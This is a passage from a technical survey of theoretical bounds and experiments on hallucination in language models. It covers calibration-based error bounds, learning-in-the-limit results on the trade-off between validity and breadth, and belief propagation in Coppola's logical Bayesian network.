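This is slightly below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is right about all the errors and wrong about the valid date, which makes up half of the examples, so err_iiv = 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so A is empty and δ = 0. The bound is then

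err ≥ 2 · 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 1 − 1/364 ≈ 0.99725

The true error rate is 364/365, or about 0.99726, so the bound is almost exact here.

If the model instead always answers 3 July, and the person was born in October, A contains only 3 July. The model gives A a probability of 1 and the training distribution gives it 0, so δ = 1. The classifier rejects the valid date and accepts one of the 364 errors, so 2 · err_iiv = 1 + 1/364 and the lower bound on the error rate is 0. The model is still wrong every time, so a large δ allows a low error rate but doesn't make one likely.

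### The single-occurrence prediction with prompts

The same argument works when the model answers questions. Kalai and colleagues replace |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. They then apply the result to a setting with arbitrary facts. Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other prompts, and "I don't know" is also valid.

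The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know", divided by the number of training examples, N. With 99 per cent probability, every learning algorithm satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to prompt c, or 364 for birthdays. For sr = 20 per cent and δ = 0, a million training examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8 per cent, and a hundred million guarantee about 18 per cent. With ten thousand examples the bound is useless, because the sampling term alone is about 0.9.

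Kalai and colleagues also show that some efficient, calibrated algorithm has an error rate of at most

sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

which is about 20 per cent for a hundred million examples. A model that memorizes every birthday it has seen and guesses uniformly for everyone else would behave like this. It makes no errors about the people who appear once. They matter only because their number indicates how many people the training data leave out.

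### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from p. Suppose a developer multiplies the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The loss changes by

−p(A) · ln s + ln(1 − p̂(A) + s · p̂(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. Suppose A makes up 50 per cent of the training distribution but the model gives it 60 per cent. The slope is then 0.1, so the developer can reduce the loss by making s slightly smaller than 1. If the model is already at a minimum of the loss, no small change in s can reduce the loss, so δ must be 0.

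Kalai and colleagues restrict this argument to models flexible enough to make such an adjustment, which large neural networks presumably are. The argument also uses the average loss over the whole distribution p, but developers can only train on a finite sample of it. The model that minimizes the loss on that sample memorizes it, and its δ can be large. The argument therefore applies to models that predict new text well, and training for many passes over a small dataset may produce a less calibrated model.

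A small δ is also a weak requirement, because δ compares probabilities at only one threshold. A model that assigns equal probability to every possible birthday has δ = 0 without any information about the person. So a model can escape the bound only by failing a fairly undemanding test of calibration.

### Two ways around the bound

A model can avoid errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions it can look up in a question-and-answer database or solve with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to all others. Such a system never hallucinates if its database is correct.

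A model that abstains keeps δ small only if its training text also contains abstentions. Suppose every question about a birthday in the training text is followed by a date, but the model always answers "I don't know". That reply has probability 1 under the model and 0 under the training distribution, so δ = 1. People who don't know a stranger's birthday seldom write that down, so ordinary text contains far fewer expressions of ignorance than a cautious model would need. Pretraining on such text pushes the model to guess. Developers can reverse this in post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they often don't, because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

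The other way to avoid falsehoods is to give up calibration without abstaining, by concentrating probability on statements that appear often in the training data. In the extreme case, the model only repeats its training sentences and loses breadth. This approach also doesn't help with a question about a birthday missing from that data, for which the only safe response is to abstain.

A generator that is on its own in the strict sense will make errors about arbitrary facts if it predicts ordinary text well. But a checker that learns from the same text has no information about the missing birthdays either, so the best it can do is reject every date for an unfamiliar person. Rejecting every date amounts to abstaining, and the theorem gives no reason to think that abstaining requires a separate component.

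### How much depends on the assumptions

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data are true, that the world does not change and that each document states at most one fact. The first two assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, so dropping them should increase hallucination.

Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumption makes avoiding hallucination harder. It requires that, after training, every unseen statement be equally likely to be true, but people have habits that make some statements more likely than others. If Alexa has a tuna sandwich every Tuesday, a model can correctly report next Tuesday's lunch without having read about it. Kalai and Vempala accept that such patterns may reduce hallucination.

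They also prove a version in which the likeliest unseen statement can be up to r times as likely as the average one, which multiplies the third term of their bound by r. With a billion false statements for every fact, r = 1,000 makes that term only 0.0003, so even fairly strong patterns that make some unseen statements likelier than others barely weaken the bound. But if the model can infer an unseen statement with near certainty, r is around a billion, and the bound no longer implies that the model will state falsehoods.

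### Errors about facts that do follow a rule

Language models also make errors about systematic facts, and the classifier argument covers these too. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must assign the same probabilities to the next word after either one. If the two prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much true text it was trained on.

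For questions with C possible answers, of which one is correct, their bound is

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt

where opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach by thresholding its probabilities. Here C = 2 and opt = 1/2, so the bound is 1/2. It has no δ, so a trigram model can't get around it by becoming miscalibrated.

A better model can fix some errors, such as miscounting letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step before answering, spells the word out and reliably finds one D. Kalai and colleagues suspect that counting letters is hard for these models partly because their input consists of tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. Other problems are too hard for any practical model. For example, no model can decrypt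 a securely encrypted message without the key, but it can still answer "I don't know".

### Testing the prediction

Kalai and colleagues did not train models to test their theorem. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on how monofacts, calibration and hallucination are related. They took film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often each record appeared in the training data. They trained each bigram model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 sampled records.

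As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. A calibrated model should have reached nearly 100 per cent. The lower figure is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the model type and the data, so they claim support only for its direction.

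Even this support is weaker than it looks, because bigram models also hallucinate for another reason. They choose the year based only on the genre, so they can easily give a drama the year of a different drama. A training set with many monofacts contains more distinct records, so there are more chances for such mix-ups. Some of the increase in hallucination may come from this limitation of bigram models rather than from missing facts.

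Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when the training data contained fewer monofacts. To test whether deliberate miscalibration helps, they trained the smallest T5 model on data with a monofact rate of about 28 per cent. They trained it normally for two thirds of training, then repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times each. Hallucination fell by roughly 40 per cent.

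The same late repetition increased hallucination in the GPT-2 models, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent. Repeating both early and late had little effect on any of the models. These results fit the theorem, which implies that a model needs some miscalibration for its hallucination rate to fall below the monofact rate, but not that all miscalibration helps.

Miao and Kearns measured hallucination by letting the models write biographies unprompted. When they prompted the small T5 model for facts such as a named person's birthday, its error rate stayed about the same after the repetition, whereas it kept falling slowly under normal training. So the model probably hallucinated less in the biographies mainly because it wrote more often about the people it had seen repeatedly. Miao and Kearns warn that models may overproduce the repeated facts. This doesn't help a user who asks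 about someone else, and it narrows the range of people the model writes about.

### Monofacts and discoveries

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to the regularity assumption. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and far more of them are false than true, a model has practically no chance of stating a new truth. But scientists can tell that some untested hypotheses are more promising than others, and a model might learn to do so too.

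They therefore separate a frontier of promising statements from the mass of arbitrary ones. Given the training data, each frontier statement has a probability of being true between α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1. If the frontier statements that a model produces have an average probability γ of being true, it can expect

γ/(1 − γ)

discoveries for each falsehood. With γ = 0.2, that is one discovery for every four falsehoods. The ratio follows directly from the definition of γ, so it says nothing about how good actual models are at finding the frontier.

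The change weakens Kalai and Vempala's bound somewhat. Suppose a calibrated model gives 30 per cent of its probability to unseen statements and a third of that to the frontier, with γ = 0.5. Then 5 per cent of its statements are discoveries and 25 per cent are false, instead of nearly 30 per cent. The monofact rate still matters, because Uzunoglu and colleagues show that the expected share of discoveries is at most

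β · (monofact rate + calibration error + sampling error)

To test this, they trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They varied the monofact rate of the training data and counted discoveries, which were outputs that exactly matched results that appeared only after the models' knowledge cutoffs. More monofacts consistently led to more discoveries, and the effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. The results are only indirect evidence for Kalai and Vempala's prediction, because the experiments measured discoveries rather than hallucinations. They do support the underlying mechanism, in which monofacts lead a model to give more probability to statements it hasn't seen.

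A developer who repeats facts to suppress hallucination may therefore also suppress discoveries. How much that matters depends on the use. One correct answer in five may be enough for a chemist who can test formulas in a laboratory, but not for someone looking up birthdays. The model could also present each formula as a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right. If that probability is accurate, the model has not stated a falsehood, even when the formula fails.

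## Can any learning procedure produce a generator that never hallucinates?

The error bounds in the previous section apply to models that predict ordinary text well. A learning procedure with a different aim can easily avoid them. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the example of a language model that never hallucinates because it only outputs "I am a language model". At the other extreme, a generator that allows every possible string has full breadth without any training, as *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) points out. It is much harder to combine breadth with validity, the property that everything the generator produces is true.

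### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study the problem as a game between a learner and an adversary. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as the set of all true statements. Both players know a list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one as the target K and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string appears eventually. After each example, the learner outputs a string that the adversary has not yet revealed. The learner gets no feedback on whether the output was right. The learner generates in the limit if, from some step on, all its outputs belong to K.

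In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) use a simple family of candidate languages whose strings are integers. One candidate, Z, contains every integer. Each of the others contains all integers from some cutoff upwards, such as 0, 1, 2, … or −5, −4, −3, …. If the true language has a cutoff, an output below it corresponds to a hallucination.

No learner can reliably identify the target among the candidates. If the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, the learner must eventually guess that the cutoff is 0, because that may be true. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses −1, then reveals −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the target is Z, but the learner has wrongly guessed a cutoff infinitely often. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identifying the target from true examples is impossible in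 general, and in 1980 Dana Angluin characterized the families for which it is possible.

Generating is easier than identifying. In the integer family, a learner that adds 1 to the largest number it has seen is always right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm generates in the limit for every countable list of candidates, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

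Generating from the first candidate on the list that fits all the examples doesn't work. If Z comes first, no example ever contradicts it, so the learner may produce numbers below the cutoff forever.

The algorithm looks for critical languages instead. At step t it considers the first t candidates and discards any that an example contradicts. A remaining candidate is critical if it is a subset of every remaining candidate before it on the list. The critical languages therefore form a chain in which each one contains the next, and the algorithm outputs an unseen string from the last. Any candidate that comes before K and lacks some string of K drops out when the adversary reveals that string. Once all such candidates are gone and the algorithm has reached K on the list, K is critical. The last language in the chain is then either K or a subset of it, so every output is valid.

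Suppose the list starts with Z and continues with the cutoffs 0, −1, −2 and so on, and the target's cutoff is −5. At the first step the algorithm considers only Z, so it may output −8, which is outside the target. Once the adversary has revealed −5 and the algorithm has gone far enough down the list, the only critical languages are Z and the integers from −5 upwards. The language with cutoff −6 also fits the examples, but it isn't critical because it is not a subset of the one with cutoff −5. The algorithm therefore generates integers from −5 upwards and makes no more errors.

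The method gives up breadth to achieve this. If the target is Z and the examples stop, the algorithm never produces a number below the smallest one it has seen. In more complicated families, the last critical language can keep shrinking. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang note in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) that for some families the algorithm's outputs make up a vanishing share of the target.

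The theorem also sets no limit on how many errors the learner makes before its errors stop. Charikar and Pabbaraju found another algorithm for which the number of examples needed depends on the target but not on the order of the examples. Since the target is unknown, the learner still can't determine when it has seen enough.

### When validity and breadth conflict

Kalavasis and colleagues replace the adversary with a source that outputs each string in K with positive probability. They define a generator's range as the set of strings it can produce, however small the probability. A learner achieves both validity and breadth if the probability that its generator's range is exactly the unseen part of K approaches 1 as the number of examples grows.

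Charikar and Pabbaraju show that no learner can achieve both for the integer family in the original game. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. Since the cutoff may be 0, the generator's range must at some point exclude all negative numbers. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the range contains nothing below −1, then reveals −2, and so on. The target turns out to be Z, but at infinitely many moments the range omits infinitely many valid numbers. The argument still works if the range may contain finitely many errors.

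The conflict disappears if we remove Z, the only candidate without a cutoff, from the list. The learner can then generate everything from the smallest number it has seen upwards, and its range is right as soon as the cutoff has appeared.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove a general version for generators where a program can decide whether any given string is in the generator's range. These include all models that produce text token by token, even if they can use tools such as a code interpreter. No such generator can achieve both validity and breadth for a family whose target cannot be identified from true examples alone. If one could, a program could compare the generator's range with each candidate on the first n strings and choose the first candidate that matches. As n grows, this would rule out every wrong candidate listed before K and so identify K, which is impossible for these families.

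For real systems, this means that training on true text alone can't be guaranteed to produce a model that can state all truths and no falsehoods, even with unlimited data and computing power. It doesn't predict how often the model will be wrong. Standard language models give every string at least a tiny probability, so by this definition they have full breadth and always count as hallucinating, however rarely they produce a falsehood. The breadth requirement is just as strict, because one missing string counts as a failure. Kalavasis and colleagues show that allowing finitely many omissions does not help if the set of strings the generator can produce must eventually stop changing.

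### What labelled errors change

If the learner also receives strings outside K, labelled as errors, it can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list. Staying with the first candidate that fits all the examples now works. If the cutoff is −5, seeing −6 labelled as an error rules out Z, and seeing −5 as a valid example rules out all higher cutoffs. If the target is Z, no error label ever appears, so the learner is right to stay with Z.

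Kalavasis and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training feedback can reduce hallucinations while limiting the loss of breadth. A generator trained this way is on its own in the training-only sense but not in the strict sense.

The theorem assumes that the learner eventually receives a correct label for every possible error. Human raters label only a small share of possible errors and sometimes mislabel them. A single label on −6 is so informative only because every candidate except Z has a cutoff, whereas a learner that is told Ana doesn't live in Oslo can't infer anything about where Ben lives.

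*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same game to checkers. The integer family shows that a checker trained only on true examples can fail just as a generator does. Suppose a checker has to decide whether a generator that can output any integer makes errors. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the checker reports errors, which is correct if the cutoff is 0. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the checker reports errors again, then does the same with −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the generator makes no errors, but the checker reports them infinitely often.

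A checker that receives labelled errors can approve the generator until it receives an error that the generator can produce. The checker's advantage in this game therefore comes from the labels, which a generator can also learn from.

### How much breadth is possible if the learner takes risks

Charikar and Pabbaraju also describe a family in which the target is either all the integers or all but one. A generator that lists 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on makes at most one error and eventually produces every valid number, even though no learner can identify the target from true examples.

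Taking risks also helps in the original integer family. Suppose that each time the learner sees a new smallest number, it guesses the next number down. If there is a cutoff, the smallest number falls only finitely many times, so the learner makes finitely many errors. If there is no cutoff, the learner keeps producing new negative numbers. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the learner's range may still be incomplete at any given moment.

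Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proved that a generator that eventually stops making errors can cover half of the target K for every countable list. They measure coverage as the share of the first n strings of K, in some fixed order, that the generator ever produces as n grows. Even a generator that knew the target could not guarantee more than half, because the adversary reveals one string for each one the generator outputs.

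An average of one half can hide large gaps, such as a topic that the generator never covers. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) therefore measures coverage in every sufficiently large region. A generator can still achieve one half on the integer family, but for any value from 0 to 1/2, some family has a target for which a generator can guarantee no more than that value. When strings correspond to points in two or more dimensions, as when a model represents text as lists of numbers, there may also be no single best generator, because improving the guarantee for one possible target can make it worse for another. A designer then has to decide which targets matter most.

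Coverage may also come too late to be useful. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) ranks the valid strings by preference and requires the generator to produce preferred strings promptly. Generators that eventually stop making errors cannot meet this requirement in general, but meaningful guarantees on both timely coverage and the hallucination rate are possible for generators that keep making occasional errors.

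Panigrahi and colleagues study learners that may keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For countable lists, learners don't need this allowance to generate in the limit, because they can already stop making errors. For uncountable collections, whose members can't be put in a numbered list, the allowance can help. For every rate above zero, there is a collection that a learner can generate with that error rate but not with a lower one. There is also a collection for which a learner may never produce a correct new string.

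Arbitrary facts can form such a collection. Suppose infinitely many people each live in either Rome or Oslo, and every combination is possible. An adversary who knows the learner's method can choose the cities so that every guess about a new person is wrong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive theorem doesn't cover this case because there are uncountably many combinations. If only finitely many people live in Oslo, the combinations are countable, and a learner that always says "Rome" makes only finitely many errors, though there could be millions.

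### Two models and a wholly true training set

Wu and colleagues consider a learner that receives random true examples and has to choose a model from a fixed set, called a hypothesis class. They prove that this learner can fail even if the class contains only two models, one of which hardly ever hallucinates.

Suppose model P draws uniformly from the integers 1 to 1,000,000,000, and model N draws uniformly from their negatives. Either all the positive numbers are valid, along with 10 million negative numbers chosen at random, or all the negative numbers are valid, along with 10 million positive numbers chosen at random. In both cases, the source picks a sign with equal probability and then outputs a random valid number with that sign.

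The learner sees 1,000 true examples. Whichever form the facts take, about 500 are positive numbers and 500 are negative, and both halves look randomly scattered. Repeated numbers could reveal which half is sparse, but there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any number repeats, so the learner can do little better than guess. If it chooses P, its hallucination rate is zero if all the positive numbers are valid, but 99 per cent if only 10 million of them are.

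The proof by Wu and colleagues uses points on a line instead of integers, which raises the wrong model's hallucination rate to 100 per cent. More examples don't help, because for any number of examples n, the adversary can scatter far more than 2n² valid points in the sparse half, making repeats unlikely. The learner then picks the wrong model with probability greater than one third for at least one version of the facts.

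Wu and colleagues conclude that learning without hallucination is statistically impossible from the training data alone. Their proof is narrower, because the learner in it fails only if it has to choose one of the two models. If it could output any distribution, it could repeat its training examples and never make an error. It would also rarely hallucinate if it could closely learn the distribution of a truthful source, since a model whose probability for every set of strings is within ε of the source's has a hallucination rate of at most ε. The theorem does rule out guarantees that depend only on the choice of hypothesis class, such as a particular transformer architecture, without any assumption about the facts.

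### Restricting what the facts can be

Wu and colleagues also prove a positive result for learners that can output any distribution. The result assumes that the set of facts belongs to a known class of possible fact sets with finite VC dimension, which measures how freely the sets in a class can vary. A class shatters a group of strings if, for every way of marking each string as valid or invalid, some set in the class contains all the strings marked valid and none of those marked invalid. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the class shatters.

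The integer family has a VC dimension of 1. It shatters any single number, because the cutoff may lie above or below it. It doesn't shatter any pair, because every candidate that contains the smaller number (say, −5) also contains the larger (−3). The VC dimension is infinite if infinitely many people can live in Rome or Oslo in any combination. With one sentence like "Ana lives in Rome" for each person, any subset of these sentences could be the true ones.

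If the VC dimension is d, a learner can keep its hallucination rate below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs is at most proportional to

(d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

The learner first discards every fact set that an example contradicts. It then picks the most informative distribution whose hallucination rate would be at most ε under every remaining fact set. The most informative distribution can be, for instance, the one with the highest entropy or the one that gives the most probability to strings outside the training data.

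In the integer family, a learner can avoid all errors by generating only numbers from the smallest it has seen upwards. By the same calculation as for a gate that passes its test without errors, 299 examples are enough to be 95 per cent confident that this range includes at least 99 per cent of what the source states. This is compatible with the conflict between validity and breadth, because if the target is Z, the range still leaves out infinitely many valid numbers. The source rarely states those numbers, so a user who cares only about common statements may not miss them.

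The learner needs no labelled errors, so the resulting generator is on its own in the strict sense. Its guarantee depends instead on the assumption that the class contains the true fact set. Logical rules, covered in the next section, are one way to make such an assumption.

Finite VC dimension doesn't help much with arbitrary facts. If a million people can each live in either of two cities, the VC dimension d is at least a million, and Wu and colleagues show that in the worst case the number of examples must grow in proportion to d/ε. They suggest that a neural network could specify the set of facts, but large networks can also have an enormous VC dimension. Wu and colleagues' learning rule is also computationally inefficient. An informative generator can still lack breadth, since it can produce a huge variety of statements from one safe area and none from any other.

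### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim more broadly that every language model a computer can run will hallucinate. They represent the truth as a function f that gives each question s a single correct answer, f(s). A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It numbers the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and numbers the questions in the same way. It then defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 0's or model 1's answer, and so on. Model 0 is then wrong about every question, and model 7 is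 wrong about every question from number 7 onwards.

The argument works for any collection of models that a program can list. According to Xu and colleagues, this includes all language models proposed so far, because their running time grows at most polynomially with input length. So there is a single computable function f that all of these models get wrong on infinitely many inputs.

But the proof constructs this f specifically to defeat the models, and it gives no reason to think that questions about where Ana lives would defeat them too. It rules out a model that can learn to answer every question correctly whatever the computable truth is. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless that is the value of f(s).

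Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, allow several acceptable answers to each question and prove a slightly stronger version of the theorem. They argue that this result cannot explain the hallucinations users encounter, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million characters, but users almost never ask one. They also prove that a suitable algorithm with enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, if the developers know in advance how long inputs tend to be.

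Suzuki and colleagues consider it an advantage that they assume nothing about the structure of language or of the truth. But a learner that assumes nothing can't infer one answer from another, so to be safe it needs examples of nearly all the questions users are likely to ask. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Even if users type only a minute fraction of them, any realistic dataset may be too small. The result is good evidence that limits on computability don't explain why chatbots invent birthdays, but it doesn't show that developers can get enough data to stop it.

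They also set aside Kalai and Vempala's bound because they take it to concern training data whose distribution differs from that of the real world. This misreads the bound, which applies even when the two distributions match. The two results are compatible, because a dataset that covers nearly all likely questions would contain few facts that appear only once.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports, as a corollary of Xu and colleagues' result, that language models cannot eliminate their own hallucinations. It concludes that external aids such as document retrieval and human intervention are indispensable. Humans may be an exception, but the diagonal argument also applies to a program that combines a language model with a retrieval system or an automatic checker, because that program still computes answers from questions. The argument is therefore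 no reason to think that adding a checker would make hallucination avoidable.

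## Can a logical graphical model generate without hallucinating?

Logical rules can specify in advance what form the facts take. For example, a model with the rule that two people who like each other will date can draw conclusions about couples who aren't in its training data. Coppola's Quantified Boolean Bayesian Network (QBBN), introduced in February 2024, is a model of this kind. He claims that it doesn't hallucinate, but it can still give confident, well-explained answers that are false. As of early 2026, Coppola had not tested it on open-ended text.

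### Propositions and rules

A proposition in the QBBN, such as like(Jack, Jill), is a statement about particular entities and is either true or false. Replacing the names with variables gives the predicate like(x, y), which has no truth value because it doesn't refer to anyone in particular. Each variable has a type, such as person or country, and only entities of that type can replace it.

Coppola labels each entity with its grammatical role and ignores the order of the entities, so Jack is the subject and Jill is the object. This keeps propositions close to the output of a dependency parser, a program that identifies which words in a sentence belong to which verb and in what role.

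Rules link predicates to each other. One of Coppola's rules is

like(x, y) and like(y, x) → date(x, y)

In ordinary logic, the arrow means the conclusion always follows, but in the QBBN it follows with some probability, which the model can learn from data. The same learned weights apply to every pair of people, so a few rules can give probabilities to an unlimited number of propositions.

Other models that combine logic and probability share weights this way. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) describes their usual building block, the parfactor, as a weighting function over predicates together with a constraint on which entities may replace the variables. For example, replacing B with "penguin" in CanFly(B) gives CanFly(penguin). Lifted inference, a family of methods for such models, saves time by reusing calculations that would otherwise be repeated for each entity.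 The QBBN does these calculations separately for each entity.

According to Coppola (2024), in *A Categorization of Complexity Classes for Information Retrieval and Synthesis*, the QBBN's rules are Horn clauses, in which one or more premises joined by "and" lead to a single conclusion. Every variable in the premises must also appear in the conclusion. This excludes the rule that two people compete if they want the same thing, because the thing they want appears only in the premises. To apply that rule, a program would have to search for a suitable thing. With D entities and N variables that appear only in the premises, there can be as many as D^N combinations to try. Without such rules, purely logical inference takes time proportional to the size of the network.

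### AND nodes and OR nodes

The network alternates between two kinds of nodes. An AND node is true exactly when all its premises are true, and it has nothing to learn. An OR node combines the different reasons for a conclusion. If g₁, …, gₙ are the AND nodes that support a proposition p, then

P(p = 1 | g₁, …, gₙ) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₀))

where s₁ is the sum of the learned weights in favour of p being true and s₀ the sum in favour of it being false. Each rule adds one weight to each sum, and which weights it adds depends on whether its premises are true. A rule can therefore affect the result even when its premises are false.

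With two reasons, X₁ and X₂, the formula can be written as

P(Y = 1 | X₁, X₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂)))

Coppola claims that this implements "or" if β₀ = −0.5 and β₁ = β₂ = 1. The table gives the probabilities that result.

| Reasons present | β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.82 |

These numbers implement "or" only if we round each probability to 0 or 1. Without rounding, a conclusion with no reason behind it still gets a probability of 38 per cent, so a model that sampled from these probabilities would assert such conclusions more than a third of the time. Larger weights can bring the formula as close to "or" as a designer likes. With β₀ = −10 and β₁ = β₂ = 20, for example, the probability is about 0.00005 without any reason and 0.99995 with one. Whether a trained network gets close depends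 on the weights it learns.

Coppola also defines an exact OR node without learned weights, for purely logical reasoning.

### Building a network for one question

No computer could store every possible proposition. Coppola's example is "x is President of the United States", which is true of one person but could be asked about billions of people. So his system stores some answers in advance and works out the others when asked.

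Suppose a user asks whether Jack is dating Jill. The program looks for rules whose conclusion has the form date(x, y), substitutes Jack and Jill for the variables, and adds an AND node with the premises like(Jack, Jill) and like(Jill, Jack). It then looks for rules that lead to each premise, and continues until no rules are left. In Coppola's example, Jack likes Jill if he is lonely or she is exciting, so the program adds lonely(Jack) and exciting(Jill). The example has no rule for whether Jill likes Jack.

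The resulting network has five propositions. The program can ignore everything else because of the Markov assumption that a node depends on the rest of the network only through its direct neighbours.

### Belief propagation on the dating example

To get an exact probability from a network with N propositions, a program may have to add up the probabilities of all 2^N combinations of true and false. Belief propagation avoids this by calculating each node's probability from messages from its neighbours. The QBBN uses Judea Pearl's version from the 1980s, in which π messages travel from causes to effects and λ messages from effects to causes.

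In Coppola's example, Jack is lonely with probability 0.3, Jill is exciting with probability 0.6, and Jill likes Jack with probability 0.4. They date exactly when they like each other. The forward value of a node z with causes a₁, …, aₙ is

π(z) = Σ P(z | a₁, …, aₙ) · π(a₁) · … · π(aₙ)

where the sum runs over all combinations of the causes. Jack fails to like Jill only if he isn't lonely and she isn't exciting, so the probability that he likes her is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72. The AND node multiplies this by the probability that she likes him, which gives 0.72 × 0.4 = 0.288 for dating.

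Now suppose we learn that Jack does like Jill. The node for this fact sends a λ message back to lonely(Jack), with one number for each possible value. If Jack is lonely, he was certain to like her, so that number is 1. If he isn't lonely, he likes her only if she is exciting, so the other number is 0.6. The node multiplies the two numbers by its prior probabilities and divides by the total:

P(lonely) = 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.3 / 0.72 ≈ 0.42

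In the same way, the probability that Jill is exciting rises from 0.6 to 0.83. A forward message raises the probability of dating from 0.288 to 0.4. The probability that Jill likes Jack stays at 0.4, because nothing in the network connects it to Jack's feelings.

One pass over the network takes time proportional to N · 2ⁿ, where n is the largest number of inputs to any node. This is much less than 2^N if no conclusion has many possible reasons. A conclusion with ten possible reasons requires checking 1,024 combinations. Coppola suggests using the noisy-OR, a simpler kind of OR node for which the work grows only in proportion to n.

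### What the experiments tested

Coppola trained the network on 4,096 synthetic examples generated with the probabilities above. With no evidence, the trained network's probability that Jack likes Jill was 0.78 instead of 0.72, and its probability that they date was 0.31 instead of 0.288. He attributes the differences to his simple training method, which used a fixed learning rate.

If the network has the right probabilities for lonely(Jack) and exciting(Jill), the combinations in which Jack has a reason to like Jill can contribute at most 0.72. At least 0.06 of the network's estimate must therefore come from the combination in which he has no reason, which has a probability of 0.28. This means the network assigns a probability of at least 0.06/0.28, or about 21 per cent, to Jack liking Jill when he has no reason to. This is a milder form of the problem with the −0.5 bias, and better training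 should reduce it.

When Coppola set one proposition to true, the other probabilities changed in the right directions. For instance, setting the proposition that the couple were dating to true raised the probabilities that Jack was lonely and that Jill was exciting.

A second experiment tested how far information travels. Coppola built a chain of eleven propositions about one person, in which the first was a coin toss and each of the others was true exactly when the one before it was. When he revealed the first, the information reached the end of the chain in one iteration, but when he revealed the last, it took 20 iterations to reach the beginning, because it moved one node at a time and there was an AND node between each proposition and the next.

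Coppola reports that belief propagation settled on stable values in all his experiments. This was to be expected, because neither network, as he describes them, contains a loop, and belief propagation always settles on the exact answer in networks without loops. The experiments show that the model can learn a small set of rules and reason with them in both directions, but neither experiment involved text or measured hallucinations.

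### When belief propagation counts the same evidence twice

In a larger knowledge base, two lines of reasoning often start from the same fact and reach the same conclusion, which creates a loop. Belief propagation may then treat the two as independent when they aren't.

One of Coppola's own examples from the complexity paper shows what can go wrong. Some friends are planning a trip to a beach town. If it is sunny they will enjoy the beach, and if it isn't they will enjoy a restaurant, so they are certain to have a good time. Suppose the chance of sun is 0.5. The network then has two reasons for a good time, each with a probability of 0.5. A noisy-OR node that treats them as independent gives

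1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The correct answer is 1, because the weather is always either sunny or not. The calculation settles on 0.75 immediately, so stable values can be wrong. The result is also coherent, because the network gives a probability of 0.25 to the friends not having a good time, and the two probabilities sum to 1. But the network's assumptions don't imply 0.75, so the result counts as a hallucination under the definition Coppola adopted in 2026.

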